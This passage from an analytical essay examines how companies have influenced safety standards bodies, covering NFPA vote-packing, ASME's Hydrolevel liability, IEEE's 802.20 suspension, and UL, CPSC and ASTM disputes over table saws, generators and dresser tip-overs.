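The oral argument had already exposed this weakness. Justice Scalia asked whether Allied could legally have telephoned the steel industry's existing members and urged them to attend, and Carlon's lawyer thought it probably could. When Chief Justice Rehnquist asked how many recruits were too many, the lawyer answered that ten people would not have led to a lawsuit if the company had normally brought five. He said there were 220 recruits at the meeting, and he apparently left the difference between ten and 220 to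 a jury. Scalia also suggested that a system that harnessed "the power of greed" to keep unsafe products off the market might not be so terrible.

That last point has some force, since competitors have both the knowledge and the money to find faults in a new product. But they can present what they know to the other members, and paying people to vote adds nothing to what those members know about fires. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission told the appeals court that giving a standards body accurate technical information about a competitor's product would generally be lawful. Carlon's lawyer conceded the same, even for companies that worked together and published a joint pamphlet.

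The majority answered the dissent by limiting its holding to associations of market participants in which a party with an economic interest helps decide the standard. It contrasted NFPA with the Western Fire Chiefs Association, another writer of model codes, where only public officials could vote. A metal-tank manufacturer had persuaded that association to discourage a rival method of repairing tanks, but the voters it had to convince did not work for the industry. In two other cases that year, appeals courts ruled for trade associations because their product standards had not restrained competition. Calkins reads those decisions as giving such associations considerable latitude, which makes the dissenters' fears look somewhat exaggerated.

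### When the standards body is liable

Carlon recovered money from a competitor, but the Supreme Court had held six years earlier, in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), that a standards body could also be liable for what its volunteers did in its name.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when a boiler's water falls too low, because the boiler may otherwise explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when it learned in early 1971 that an important customer was switching to Hydrolevel, whose device included a time delay.

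The scheme needed only one letter, according to the court's opinion on FindLaw. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft an inquiry asking whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to invite a negative answer. Another vice president of the company sent it to ASME, where the staff forwarded it to Hardin as usual. Hardin wrote the reply and called it "unofficial" to avoid showing it to the whole subcommittee, but it went out on ASME stationery over the signature of an ASME employee. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

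Hydrolevel learned of the reply from a former customer and demanded a correction in March 1972. The subcommittee voted to confirm the relevant part of the original reply. James, who had by then become the subcommittee's chairman, reported the result to the parent committee, which also stood by the reply. James's part in drafting the inquiry came out only in 1975, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within a few months, but before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

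The companies behind the letter settled for $800,000 in total. ASME went to trial and faced a judgment of more than $7 million, but the appeals court found the damages excessive and ordered them recalculated. The Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability because Hardin had acted with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders could reasonably take his letter for ASME's own view. ASME was liable even though its leaders had not approved the scheme and it gained nothing from it. The majority reasoned that if a standards body were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason to know as little as possible about its volunteers.

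Justice Powell objected, in a dissent that two other justices joined, that the ruling came close to imposing strict liability on a non-profit organisation. ASME received between 20,000 and 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and Powell thought it might stop answering them. NFPA, IEEE and ASTM had all filed briefs on ASME's side. By then, however, ASME had begun to publish its written interpretations, and in a few cases the closer scrutiny revealed technical errors, which it corrected. The court left open whether a standards body would be liable for an honest interpretation that had reasonable support on safety grounds.

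Congress reduced the antitrust risk to standards bodies in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. A developer that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of its standards work can limit its liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. Courts must also judge its standards work under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits of the conduct against the harm to competition. To qualify, a body needs much the same procedural safeguards that ANSI requires of the developers it accredits.

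The act does not cover the companies that take part. A company that packed a meeting as Allied did would still risk triple damages, but the organisation that hosted the meeting would not if it had filed its notice. This division seems sensible because the company gains from the scheme and usually knows much more about it than the organisation does.

### IEEE suspends the 802.20 working group

IEEE's 802.20 group was developing a standard for mobile broadband access. O'Reilly's *IEEE 802.20 Mobile-Fi* describes how the group received a proposed draft from Qualcomm in January 2006. The draft competed with mobile WiMAX, which another IEEE group had already standardised. Qualcomm had a strong interest in the result because it had acquired the technology behind the proposal when it bought Flarion. Intel, Samsung and Motorola had an interest in WiMAX.

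Members of the group voted as individuals and earned voting rights by taking part, so a company could gain votes by sending more people or paying consultants to attend. Fierce Network, a trade publication, reported an estimate that Qualcomm held between two-thirds and three-quarters of the votes. Three-quarters would be enough to meet IEEE's 75% approval threshold without anyone else's support. IEEE's public memos on the dispute did not name Qualcomm or any other company.

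Members had been filing appeals since the 802.20 working group began. According to RF Globalnet's *IEEE-SA Suspends Activities Of 802.20 (WiMAX Alternative) Working Group* (2006), three appeals from WiMAX backers such as Intel and Samsung were pending by June 2006. Qualcomm accused Intel and Motorola of stalling a competitor to WiMAX. Both sides could be right, since a company may have a good procedural case and also benefit from delay.

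IEEE warned the group on 5 May that it was concerned about dominance and that "disclosures of true affiliations have been materially incomplete". Steve Mills, who chaired the IEEE SA Standards Board, repeated the warning in a June memo (Mills (2006), in *Update on IEEE 802.20*). If ten consultants attend under their own firms' names and don't disclose that the same company is paying them all, they look like independent engineers.

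On 8 June the Standards Board suspended all of the group's work until 1 October and cancelled its next two meetings. According to *Status of 802.20* (Mills, 2006), it did so because the group had become far more contentious than IEEE was used to and a preliminary investigation had found a lack of transparency, "possible 'dominance'" and other irregularities. The board also froze the membership, so nobody could gain or lose voting rights during the suspension and neither side could use the summer to recruit voters.

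The board then invited written evidence of up to 2,500 words per submission, due by 31 August. IEEE (2006) refused anonymous submissions. Witnesses had to name their employer and anyone else who had funded the submission or their participation in IEEE 802, the committee that oversees the group. This made the evidence easier to judge and obliged witnesses to disclose the information that IEEE thought some members had been hiding. But it may have discouraged employees from reporting on their own companies, especially as IEEE reserved the right to decide whether to reveal their names.

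In September the board replaced all of the group's officers to provide neutral leadership, Converge Digest reported. The plan also created new committees for balloting and resolving ballot comments, and tightened the rules on disclosing affiliations.

The dispute continued after new officers took over. In November, *Critical Failures the IEEE 802.20 Technology Selection Process Document* (Jette, Oprescu-Surcobe and colleagues, 2006) criticised how the group chose its technology. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Motorola. In July 2007 IEEE 802's executive committee replaced individual votes with one vote per organisation. A company could still gain votes by encouraging its business partners to join, as companies did that year in the national committees that voted on a document format at JTC 1.

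IEEE approved the 802.20 standard in June 2008, about two years after the suspension. It had little commercial success, and in 2011 the working group went into hibernation for lack of activity. The suspension can explain only part of that, because mobile WiMAX had a head start when Qualcomm submitted its proposal.

### Correction by a court and by the standards body

IEEE acted much faster than the courts. Its new leadership plan came about four months after the May warning, and the change to one vote per organisation followed ten months later. The Supreme Court decided Carlon's case eight years after the vote in Boston, and by then the tubing was in the code without the height limit. Hydrolevel's case reached the Supreme Court eleven years after the letter, with the amount of damages still in dispute.

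The remedies differed just as much. The courts awarded money to an injured competitor but did not rerun NFPA's vote or add the tubing to the code. IEEE paid nobody, but it could stop the work before a tainted draft became a standard and then change who ran the group and how it voted. IEEE's kind of remedy is more useful for a safety requirement, because damages compensate a company for lost sales, while the people the requirement would have protected need the committee to reach a sound decision.

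Courts can find out more about what happened because they can compel witnesses to testify and companies to hand over documents. IEEE depended on what people chose to submit. To correct itself, a standards body must also be willing to act against its own volunteers. ASME's committee stood by the misleading letter when Hydrolevel complained, and NFPA's appeals bodies let the Boston vote stand because the recruits had satisfied the 30-day rule and the doubts about fire remained. The possibility of a lawsuit gives such bodies a reason to investigate more thoroughly. It may have influenced IEEE too, since Mills sent copies of his June memo to two lawyers.

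A suspension also delays the work, which can help a side that wants to stall. Qualcomm had accused its rivals of stalling, and IEEE's remedy stopped the group's work for several months while WiMAX was already on its way to market. The board argued that continuing would have wasted effort, because the pending appeals could have undone whatever the group decided. That was probably right in 2006, when the delay hurt companies. If the group had been writing a requirement to prevent fires, opponents could have delayed it for months by making the process contentious enough to suspend.

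## Table saws and portable generators at UL

Steel companies had to recruit new voters to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code, but saw manufacturers did not need to do this at Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing organisation that also writes safety standards. In 2003 UL's regular panel rejected a requirement that table saws stop on contact with skin, and similar proposals failed in 2015 and 2016. UL published a strict standard to prevent carbon monoxide poisoning from portable generators, but the manufacturers' association published a weaker one for the same machines. Both disputes moved to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

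### How a saw detects a finger

On a table saw, a spinning blade sticks up through a table and the operator pushes the wood into it by hand. About 28,300 people went to US emergency rooms in 2001 after touching the blade, and 15% of these injuries were amputations, according to CPSC's *Petition for Performance Standards for Table Saws* (2006). Including injuries treated in doctors' offices and clinics, the total was 55,300. These injuries cost $2.13 billion, while Americans spent $300 million to $400 million a year on table saws.

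Stephen Gass patented a system to reduce blade-contact injuries and founded SawStop with partners. A SawStop saw puts a weak electrical signal on the blade. When a finger touches the blade, the body's capacitance (its ability to hold electric charge) changes the signal. The saw then triggers a brake that stops the blade, and the blade's momentum pulls it below the table. A faster-moving hand gets a deeper cut. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) reports tests in which a probe standing in for a finger received cuts of 1.5 to 2.8 mm.

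Each stop uses up a $95 brake cartridge and usually ruins a blade worth $30 to $90. SawStop estimates this happens about once every nine years of use. Metal and very wet wood also conduct electricity and can set off the brake, so the saw has a bypass mode for cutting them. Other designs avoid some of these costs. Bosch's Reaxx saw used a small explosive charge to drop the blade without damaging it, and the Felder Group sells an expensive saw that senses an approaching hand and pulls the blade down with electromagnets.

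### The 2003 vote

In 1998, CPSC staff wrote to UL about table saw injuries. Manufacturers blamed misuse and preferred to educate users, so their trade association, the Power Tool Institute (PTI), made a safety video. In 2001, CPSC staff tested a prototype with Gass's technology. They worried about false stops and the robustness of the parts, but concluded that a performance requirement was technically feasible.

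UL adopted ANSI's consensus process in June 2000. Its panels consisted of producers, users and general interest members, and no category could hold more than half the seats. A proposal needed two-thirds of the vote to pass, so manufacturers could hold enough seats to block one on their own. CPSC staff took part but did not vote.

The panel for electric tools first met in February 2003 and considered two proposals. SawStop proposed requiring every saw to detect contact with a person and react. A working group proposed requiring a riving knife, a curved plate behind the blade that keeps the wood from pinching the blade and shooting back at the operator. European saws already had one. The panel approved the riving knife and rejected the detection requirement, citing doubts about the technology's reliability, durability and feasibility. It also cited the force of the brake on small saws and the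 profit the requirement would bring the patent holder.

Some of these doubts were reasonable, since nobody could buy a saw with the technology until 2004. The riving knife, however, addressed a smaller part of the problem: kickback, in which the saw throws wood back. Kickback caused about 9,300 of the 28,300 emergency-room injuries in 2001, while 16,000 happened without it. UL added the knife to its standard, UL 987, in January 2005, but saws already on the market did not have to comply until 2014.

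UL's standards organisation, now called ULSE, has since divided voters into eight interest categories. ULSE (2025) still allows one category to hold half of a panel, but ULSE must try to reduce that share to 33%. ANSI approved these procedures despite its own one-third criterion for safety standards. The categories separate producers from their "supply chain", which includes component makers, distributors and retailers. A panel could therefore meet the 33% target for every category and still give nearly two-thirds of its seats to companies that make or sell the product or its parts.

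### The manufacturers' objections

SawStop's founders petitioned the CPSC in April 2003 for a federal rule requiring that a table saw cut a person no deeper than an eighth of an inch when the hand approached the blade at one foot per second. PTI, whose members sold most of the table saws in the country, sent the most detailed objections.

One objection concerned hand speed. PTI's members had measured hands moving at up to 200 inches per second during kickback and 60 during a slip, compared with 12 in the petition. A brake that worked in the petitioners' test might therefore fail in many real accidents. CPSC staff replied that people normally feed wood at 2 to 4 inches per second and that many victims described a lapse of attention, but agreed that the question needed more study.

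PTI also objected to the cost, estimating that redesign and retooling would cost each company $2 million to $10 million and could raise the price of a saw by more than $150. Gass later said that SawStop had spent about $700,000 on tooling for its first bench saw, the small portable type. Salon (2013) reported that manufacturers also argued the added cost would destroy the market for saws selling for as little as $100. This was probably their strongest point about cost, because a $150 increase matters far more on a $100 saw than on a $3,000 one.

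Manufacturers and many woodworkers worried that a rule would give SawStop a monopoly because of its patents. CPSC staff answered that a rule would set a level of performance and let manufacturers choose the technology. The wording would allow that choice, but this would be little help to a manufacturer if patents covered every practical way to comply.

PTI members formed a joint venture to develop both a rival skin-sensing system and a better guard, according to court testimony in Fine Woodworking's *Table Saws Under Siege*. A former Ryobi executive testified that in more than 30 years he had never seen these fierce competitors cooperate like this. The guard reached the market in 2007. JLC's *Regulators Consider New Table-Saw Safety Standard* reports that many people saw the guard as the industry's cheaper alternative to SawStop.

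The guard also mattered legally because the CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard if it adequately reduces the risk. CPSC staff recommended starting a rule in June 2006. When the commissioners voted in July, Nancy Nord wanted to wait until she had a clearer picture of the industry's recent efforts and of whether a rule could avoid favouring one technology (*Statement of the Honorable Nancy A. Nord*, 2006). The commission voted 2–1 to begin, but the chairman resigned soon afterwards, leaving a 1–1 deadlock, according to Woodshop News' *Letter to the Editor*, a reply to PTI. The CPSC did not formally start the rulemaking until October 2011.

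### Better guards and the injury data

The older guard was a single unit that operators had to remove to cut a groove, and they often left it off. The new guard was modular, so operators could remove parts of it and keep the riving knife on for most cuts. UL 987 required the modular guard from January 2010.

Injuries did not fall. The table gives the CPSC's estimates of emergency-room visits for blade contact, from its 2023 proposal.

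| Year | Injuries | Saws in use | Injuries per 10,000 saws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30,100 | 8.7 million | 34.7 |
| 2015 | 30,800 | 8.3 million | 37.2 |
| 2020 | 34,600 | 8.8 million | 39.1 |
| 2021 | 30,000 | 10.0 million | 29.9 |

The CPSC found no statistically significant trend in either the number of injuries or the injury rate. But in a special study of accidents in 2017, it found that the risk was 7.2 times as high on saws without the new guard system. PTI took the higher risk on those saws as proof that the voluntary standard was working.

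The two findings are hard to reconcile. If half the saws in use had the new guards, and the guards cut the risk to a seventh, total injuries should have fallen by about 43%. The sampling error in the annual estimates is too small to hide a drop of that size. The special study covered only one year, and investigators could not identify the guard in about a fifth of the cases. Buyers of the newer saws may also have been more cautious. On the other hand, the CPSC had no data on how much people used their saws, and PTI estimated that only a third of contractor saws and a quarter of cabinet saws sold in 2017 had the new system. Slow adoption of the new system on these larger saws may have hidden some of the benefit.

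Operators also kept taking the guard off. PTI analysed 299 accidents from 2007 to 2015 and found that 35% involved saws with modular guards. More than half of those users had removed the guard before the accident. The modular guard did not solve the problem that had led CPSC staff to write to UL in 1998, though it may well protect people who leave it on.

### The second attempt at UL

By November 2011 a small UL working group was discussing how fast hands move in accidents and how deep a cut would be acceptable. *Underwriters Laboratories (UL) Table Saw Working Group Meeting* (Paul, 2011) lists Gass and representatives of UL, PTI and Black & Decker among the participants.

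UL then did its own research and chose 4 mm as the limit for cut depth because deeper cuts to a finger tend to need more than simple treatment. UL (2015) recommended a test speed of 1 metre per second, more than three times the speed in SawStop's petition, but acknowledged that some injuries could happen at higher speeds. In 2014 UL had circulated a draft that included tests on an artificial finger at three speeds, and CPSC (2014) supported the draft.

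UL held a ballot in 2015 on adding the detection requirement to UL 987, and it failed. The 2016 ballot combined the requirement with a proposal to adopt an international standard for portable table saws, as CPSC (2016) described in a letter to UL. UL published the international standard that year as UL 62841-3-1, without the detection requirement.

In 2017 UL issued its test method as a "recommended practice". Manufacturers could use the test to show how well their saws protected a finger, but none had to run or pass it. UL told the CPSC that it published the document because it believed the technology would further reduce injuries. UL and the CPSC's staff both favoured the requirement, but neither could persuade two-thirds of the panel to support it.

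### The CPSC's proposed rules

The CPSC voted 3–2 in May 2017 to propose a rule (*Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws*, 2017), and it proposed a revised version in 2023. Both versions would have limited the depth of cut in a test probe approaching the blade at 1 metre per second to 3.5 mm. CPSC staff started from UL's 4 mm figure and subtracted 0.5 mm because the probe has no outer layer of skin.

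PTI objected that UL's proposals had also included tests at higher speeds. CPSC staff answered that the depth of cut rose in proportion to speed, so one test was enough. They also cited an analysis by Gass that put the likely speed in accidents below 0.4 metres per second. Gass had an obvious interest in that figure, although victims' descriptions of their accidents gave it some support.

The CPSC estimated in 2023 that the rule would prevent or reduce the severity of 49,176 injuries a year. Its cost estimates varied widely, mostly because SawStop and PTI disagreed about how much the technology would add to the price of a saw.

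| CPSC estimate, in 2021 dollars | Low-cost case | High-cost case |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in annual saw sales | 17% | 50% |
| Annual cost | $208 million | $401 million |
| Annual net benefit | $2.32 billion | $1.28 billion |

The net benefits look slightly too high. The CPSC assumed the technology would eliminate 90% of injury costs, but its final calculation used 100%. Correcting for this gives net benefits of about $2.07 billion and $1.11 billion, so the rule's estimated benefits still exceed its costs.

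Two other assumptions matter more. Pain and suffering, which the CPSC valued from jury awards, made up 69% of injury costs. If only medical bills and lost work were counted, the benefit per bench saw would be roughly $1,000, between the low cost estimate of $338 and the high one of $1,210. The CPSC also assumed that modular guards had achieved little. If the special study's findings about them were correct, the agency conceded, the net benefits "would not be strongly negative and could be positive". The case for the rule therefore depended heavily on the flat injury trend.

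Small manufacturers had the most to lose. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small businesses within the federal government, warned that most, if not all, of them would leave the market. The office had earlier suggested letting a company keep selling ordinary saws if it also offered one with the technology. This would have kept $100 saws on the market but left their buyers without the technology's protection.

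### The patent dispute

Bosch's experience gave the monopoly argument some support. Its Reaxx saw protected users' fingers in a different way from SawStop's. But Bosch could not sell it in the United States after the US International Trade Commission barred its import in January 2017 for infringing two SawStop patents.

In February 2024, SawStop promised to open one important patent to everyone once a rule took effect, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (2024). The Power Tool Institute was not satisfied, and its *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule* listed other patents that could still block competitors, including one on using the blade's momentum to retract it, due to expire in 2026. It also noted that SawStop had sued Felder in May 2024, after the CPSC had cited Felder's system as an alternative.

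A UL standard might have handled patent licensing better than a federal rule. UL follows ANSI's patent policy, which calls for assurances about licences, while the CPSC has no power to license patents or control prices. The opponents who kept the requirement out of UL's standard also gave up those assurances, though they may have expected even "reasonable" royalties to be expensive.

Commissioner Peter Feldman voted against the 2023 proposal, arguing in a statement attached to the minutes that the rule was not ready and would create a harmful monopoly (CPSC, 2023). In August 2025, as acting chairman, he announced that the agency would drop it. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* criticised rules that impose unnecessary costs or reduce competition. ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws* reported that consumer advocates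 called the decision "politics and cruelty" and predicted more amputations. The withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025, and any future attempt at a rule has to start with a new proposal (CPSC, 2025).

One day later, UL revised UL 987 to add requirements for fixed table saws, effective in March 2027. The changes listed in Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2026) include a label instructing operators to use the guard whenever possible and never reach around the blade. The skin-sensing technology is spreading without a rule. Major contractors widely require it, according to ENR's *Trump administration drops planned consumer table saw safety rule*, but home woodworkers and smaller contractors have yet to adopt it.

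### Two remedies for carbon monoxide

A portable generator burns petrol, and its exhaust contains carbon monoxide, a gas with no colour or smell. It binds to haemoglobin in the blood in place of oxygen, so people can pass out before they notice anything wrong. Many victims ran a generator in a garage or basement after a storm cut off their electricity.

Manufacturers can build generator engines that emit less carbon monoxide, or add a sensor that shuts the engine off when the gas builds up nearby. The sensor works best in an enclosed space. If the generator stands outside an open window, wind may carry the exhaust indoors while the air around the sensor stays fairly clean. Lower emissions help in both places, but even a cleaner engine can eventually produce a deadly concentration in a closed room.

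UL 2201 has required both remedies since its 2018 edition. The Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association (PGMA) revised its own standard, ANSI/PGMA G300, the same year to require only the sensor. The shut-off limits are in parts per million (ppm) of carbon monoxide in air.

| Requirement | UL 2201 | ANSI/PGMA G300 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum emissions | 150 grams per hour | No limit |
| Shut-off at a 10-minute average of | 150 ppm | 400 ppm |
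| Shut-off at a momentary level of | 400 ppm | 800 ppm |

NIST simulated generators meeting UL 2201 and generators meeting G300 for the CPSC, using a computer model of how air moves through buildings. The simulations covered 40 model houses and garages and the weather on 28 days. CPSC staff applied the results to 511 deaths from 2004 to 2012 and estimated that generators meeting UL 2201 would have prevented nearly all of them, and generators meeting G300 about 87%. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked as designed, so both kinds of generator could prevent fewer deaths in practice.

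G300 would therefore have prevented about seven in eight of the deaths. In practice, each standard's effect also depends on how many manufacturers follow it. If 80% of generators met G300, it would prevent about 70% of deaths, far more than UL 2201 would if only 10% of generators met it.

### Why ANSI allows rival standards

ANSI accredits both UL and PGMA based on how they reach decisions, and it does not set a minimum level of safety for generators. The two organizations can therefore both follow a fair process, with different voters, and arrive at different limits.

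Under ANSI's rules on conflicting standards, an objection to a new project leads to a meeting but does not bind the developer. Revisions can avoid even this step, because ULSE's procedures do not require a new project announcement when UL revises a standard that is continuously open to proposals. ULSE has a policy against conflicts with national installation codes and federal regulations, but it does not cover conflicts with another developer's weaker product standard.

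Allowing rival standards lets supporters of a useful requirement take it to another developer if one panel blocks it, and a manufacturers' group may write a standard that more companies will use. But a manufacturer that dislikes the stricter standard can choose the weaker one and still advertise compliance with an American National Standard.

The CPSC considered whether it could rely on UL 2201 or G300. It tentatively concluded that UL 2201 would reduce the risk enough but that too few manufacturers were likely to follow it. More manufacturers supported G300, but the agency found its protection inadequate and also doubted that enough of them would comply with it. Neither standard met both conditions that would have required the CPSC to rely on it instead of issuing a mandatory rule.

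In 2016 the CPSC proposed limits on generator emissions that varied with engine size. Its revised proposal of April 2023 added an automatic shut-off requirement and used the levels in UL 2201. By September 2025 the proposal had not become a binding rule, and the agency's list of federal standards used in place of voluntary ones did not include generators.

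## Dressers that tip over at ASTM

In 2018 an ASTM subcommittee rejected a proposal to test the stability of dressers with a 60-pound (27 kg) weight instead of a 50-pound (23 kg) one. Less than five years later, after Congress had set a deadline, ASTM published a standard with the 60-pound weight and three tougher tests, and the CPSC made it mandatory.

### How a dresser falls on a child

At least 199 children in the United States died between January 2000 and April 2022 when a dresser or similar unit tipped over, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2022). Of these children, 171 were three or younger. A television also fell in 104 of the deaths. Emergency rooms treated an estimated 60,100 children for tip-over injuries from 2006 to 2021, or about 3,800 a year.

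A dresser tips forward around its front feet. Its centre of gravity is behind those feet, so its weight holds it upright with a turning force equal to the weight times the horizontal distance between the two. If a dresser weighs 120 pounds and its centre of gravity is 6 inches (half a foot) behind the front feet, it resists tipping with 60 pound-feet. A 50-pound weight on the edge of an open drawer, one foot in front of the feet, produces 50 pound-feet, so the dresser stands. Opening the other drawers might move the centre of gravity 2 inches forward. That cuts the resistance to 40 pound-feet, and the same weight now tips the dresser over.

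ASTM first published F2057, its standard for dressers, in 2000. The 2019 edition still had only two stability tests, both with an empty dresser on a hard, level floor. In one, the tester opened all the drawers and checked that the dresser stayed up. In the other, the tester put 50 pounds on the front of one open drawer while the others stayed shut.

Real accidents happened under different conditions. Among the 95 deaths that did not involve a television, the drawers had something in them in 53 of the 56 cases where investigators knew whether they were empty. The dresser stood on carpet, which makes it less stable, in 47 of 58 known cases, and the child was climbing in 37 of 49.

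A climbing child also pulls harder on a dresser than an equal weight placed on a drawer, because the child's body hangs beyond the drawer's edge. The CPSC calculated that 64 pounds on a drawer roughly matches a climbing child of 40 pounds. At that ratio, ASTM's 50-pound weight simulated a child of about 31 pounds, slightly less than the CPSC's median of 32 pounds for children in reported accidents. The consumer group Kids In Danger tested 19 units with added conditions for its report *Furniture Stability*. Nine passed ASTM's tests, and only two passed both those and the additional tests.

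F2057 also required manufacturers to supply a strap for fixing the dresser to the wall. CPSC staff never accepted the strap as a substitute for stability, since many families don't install one. They opposed testing dressers attached to the wall in a 1999 ballot, and the CPSC (2006) reminded the subcommittee of this.

### What ASTM does with a negative vote

A negative vote at ASTM can end in three ways. The voter may withdraw it, often after a small change to the text. The committee may accept it as persuasive and redraft the item for another ballot. Otherwise, the members must vote that the objection is not persuasive before the item can go ahead.

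The subcommittee on furniture safety dealt with several negative votes in November 2020, as recorded in CPSC's *Teleconference/Web meeting with the ASTM F15.42 Furniture Subcommittee* (2020). Two concerned the test apparatus, and members resolved them at the meeting with editorial changes. A third concerned where to place the test weight. A motion to find that vote not persuasive failed, so the item went back to a task group for new wording.

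A lone objector can therefore make the other members vote on the reasons for an objection, but can stop the item only if some of them agree. The vote protects a minority with a good argument better than a written reply from the drafting group would. It also takes time, especially when dozens of members object at once.

### Ten more pounds

Consumer Reports, a magazine that tests products, took its results to the subcommittee's meeting on 4 May 2018. According to Furniture World's *AHFA Opposes Changes to Stability Standard Proposed by Consumer Reports* (2018), 23 of the 30 dressers it tested stayed upright with a 50-pound weight, and 16 did with a 60-pound weight. Janet McGee, whose son Ted had died under a dresser in 2016, and Erica Fried, who had lost her daughter Harper, also spoke.

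Don Huber of Consumer Reports then moved to raise the test weight to 60 pounds. The motion failed with 20 votes against, 9 in favour and 8 abstentions, according to CPSC's *ASTM F15.42 (Furniture Safety) Subcommittee Meeting* (2018). If the motion had passed, the proposal would have gone to a ballot of ASTM's whole consumer products committee, where opponents would have had to defend written objections. The subcommittee postponed a second motion to cover dressers of 30 inches or less.

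The American Home Furnishings Alliance (AHFA), the manufacturers' trade association, voted against the heavier weight. It argued that 50 pounds was already the weight of a very heavy child on their fifth birthday, and 60 pounds the weight of a very heavy child on their sixth. Of 159 children under six who had died, it said, 153 were under five, and a television had fallen in five of the other six cases. AHFA also said that tests of products from 11 or 12 companies revealed little about an industry with hundreds of companies.

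AHFA was right that the deaths of five-year-olds gave little support for a heavier weight. But younger children were dying too, and a climbing three- or four-year-old can exert more force than a 50-pound weight. Consumer Reports reached the better conclusion, but its argument was incomplete. The CPSC later supplied the missing evidence by commissioning a University of Michigan study of the forces that climbing children produce.

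Opponents also pointed out that none of the dressers identified in fatal accidents had met the 2014 edition of the standard. This was weak evidence, because the manufacturer was known in only 6% of those cases. By 2022, CPSC staff had been able to determine whether the dresser met the current stability tests in 156 non-fatal accidents, and in 50 of them it did.

In February 2019 the CPSC's acting chairman, Ann Marie Buerkle, asked ASTM to adopt the 60-pound weight and cover dressers between 27 and 30 inches high, Intertek reported. That spring ASTM balloted the heavier weight and a proposal to cover children up to 72 months old. Both drew so many negative votes that the chair sent them to a separate ballot instead of working through them at the May meeting, according to CPSC's *F15.42 Clothing Storage Units Fall Subcommittee meeting* (2019). Some members doubted that drawer glides could support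 60 pounds, and others still wanted data on older children. Manufacturers and a testing company also worried that tests on carpet would not give repeatable results.

ASTM's August 2019 edition lowered the minimum height to 27 inches but kept the 50-pound weight. The subcommittee had meanwhile created task groups on loaded drawers and the forces a moving child exerts. In November 2020, four of its nine task groups reported no recent meetings or work, one because it was waiting for the CPSC's climbing data.

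### A federal rule and a way around it

The CPSC had already tried recalls, which covered about 21.5 million units between 2000 and mid-2022. It began work on its own rule in November 2017 and proposed one in February 2022. The rule would give each dresser a stability rating based on its resistance to tipping and the forces of a child climbing or pulling on it.

AHFA tested hundreds of dressers and none reached the minimum rating of 1, according to its *Updates Advance for New Stability Rule* (2022). Some dressers with interlocks, which stop a child from opening several drawers at once, needed only minor changes. Those without interlocks needed a redesign or a lot of extra weight at the back, which would make them more expensive to ship.

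Congress was considering the Stop Tip-overs of Unstable, Risky Dressers on Youth (STURDY) Act. The original version would have let the CPSC write a standard quickly with little input from manufacturers. AHFA negotiated an amendment that required the agency to adopt ASTM's standard instead, if the standard met conditions listed in the bill. Kids In Danger, Consumer Reports and Parents Against Tip-Overs (PAT), a group of bereaved families, supported the amended bill, and a Senate committee approved it in May 2022.

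By August, the ASTM subcommittee had approved the 60-pound weight and new tests for loaded drawers, carpet and a child's pull. CPSC staff had voted against the new tests in June. They objected that the tests separated conditions that occur together in accidents, that a 60-pound weight at the edge of a drawer exerted substantially less force than a climbing child, and that the pull was too weak.

The CPSC voted 3–1 in October 2022 to issue its own rule, which was due to take effect in May 2023. On 29 December, President Biden signed the STURDY Act. A voluntary standard could qualify under the act only if it was published within 60 days. If none qualified, the CPSC had to issue a standard under the act within a year.

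Opponents of a requirement can usually keep selling the same product while the committee argues, but because of the deadline, a stalemate at ASTM would have left manufacturers with a federal rule they liked much less. ASTM published the new edition, F2057-23, on 6 February 2023, 39 days after the signing.

### The three sets of tests

The table compares the 2019 edition with the CPSC's 2022 rule and the final text, ASTM International's *Standard Safety Specification for Clothing Storage Units* (2023).

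| | F2057-19 | CPSC's 2022 rule | F2057-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum height | 27 inches | 27 inches | 27 inches |
| Minimum weight of the unit | None | 57 lb with filled drawers | 30 lb empty |
| Minimum closed storage | None | More than 1.3 cubic feet | 3.2 cubic feet |
| Clothing in the drawers | None | 8.5 lb per cubic foot | 8.5 lb per cubic foot |
| Simulated carpet | None | Tilt equal to a 0.43-inch block | 0.43-inch block under the back |
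| Child's weight | 50 lb on one open drawer, the rest shut | Calculated from climbing forces | 60 lb on one drawer, all drawers open |
| Child's pull | None | Calculated from children's strength | 10 lb |
| Clothing, carpet and child combined | No | Yes | No |

F2057-23 covers most of the gaps in the old tests, but in separate tests. The dresser has to hold 60 pounds while tilted forward with its drawers open, but the drawers are empty. The test with simulated clothing does not simulate a child. If an interlock prevents some drawers from opening, the tester leaves them closed. The 10-pound pull is also well below the 17.2 pounds that children aged two to five can pull on average.

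The final text, F2057-23, did improve the scope in one respect, by replacing the 2019 edition's exemption for nightstands with a minimum storage volume. Under the exemption, a manufacturer might have avoided the tests by calling a small dresser a nightstand.

### The CPSC accepts ASTM's text

The day after F2057-23 was published, PAT and AHFA jointly wrote to ask the CPSC to consider making it mandatory. Kids In Danger and Consumer Reports also urged adoption, as CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2023) recounts. On 19 April the commissioners voted 3–1 that the standard met the STURDY Act's conditions. The standard replaced the agency's own rule, which never took effect, and applies to dressers made after 1 September 2023. States may not set different requirements for the same hazard.

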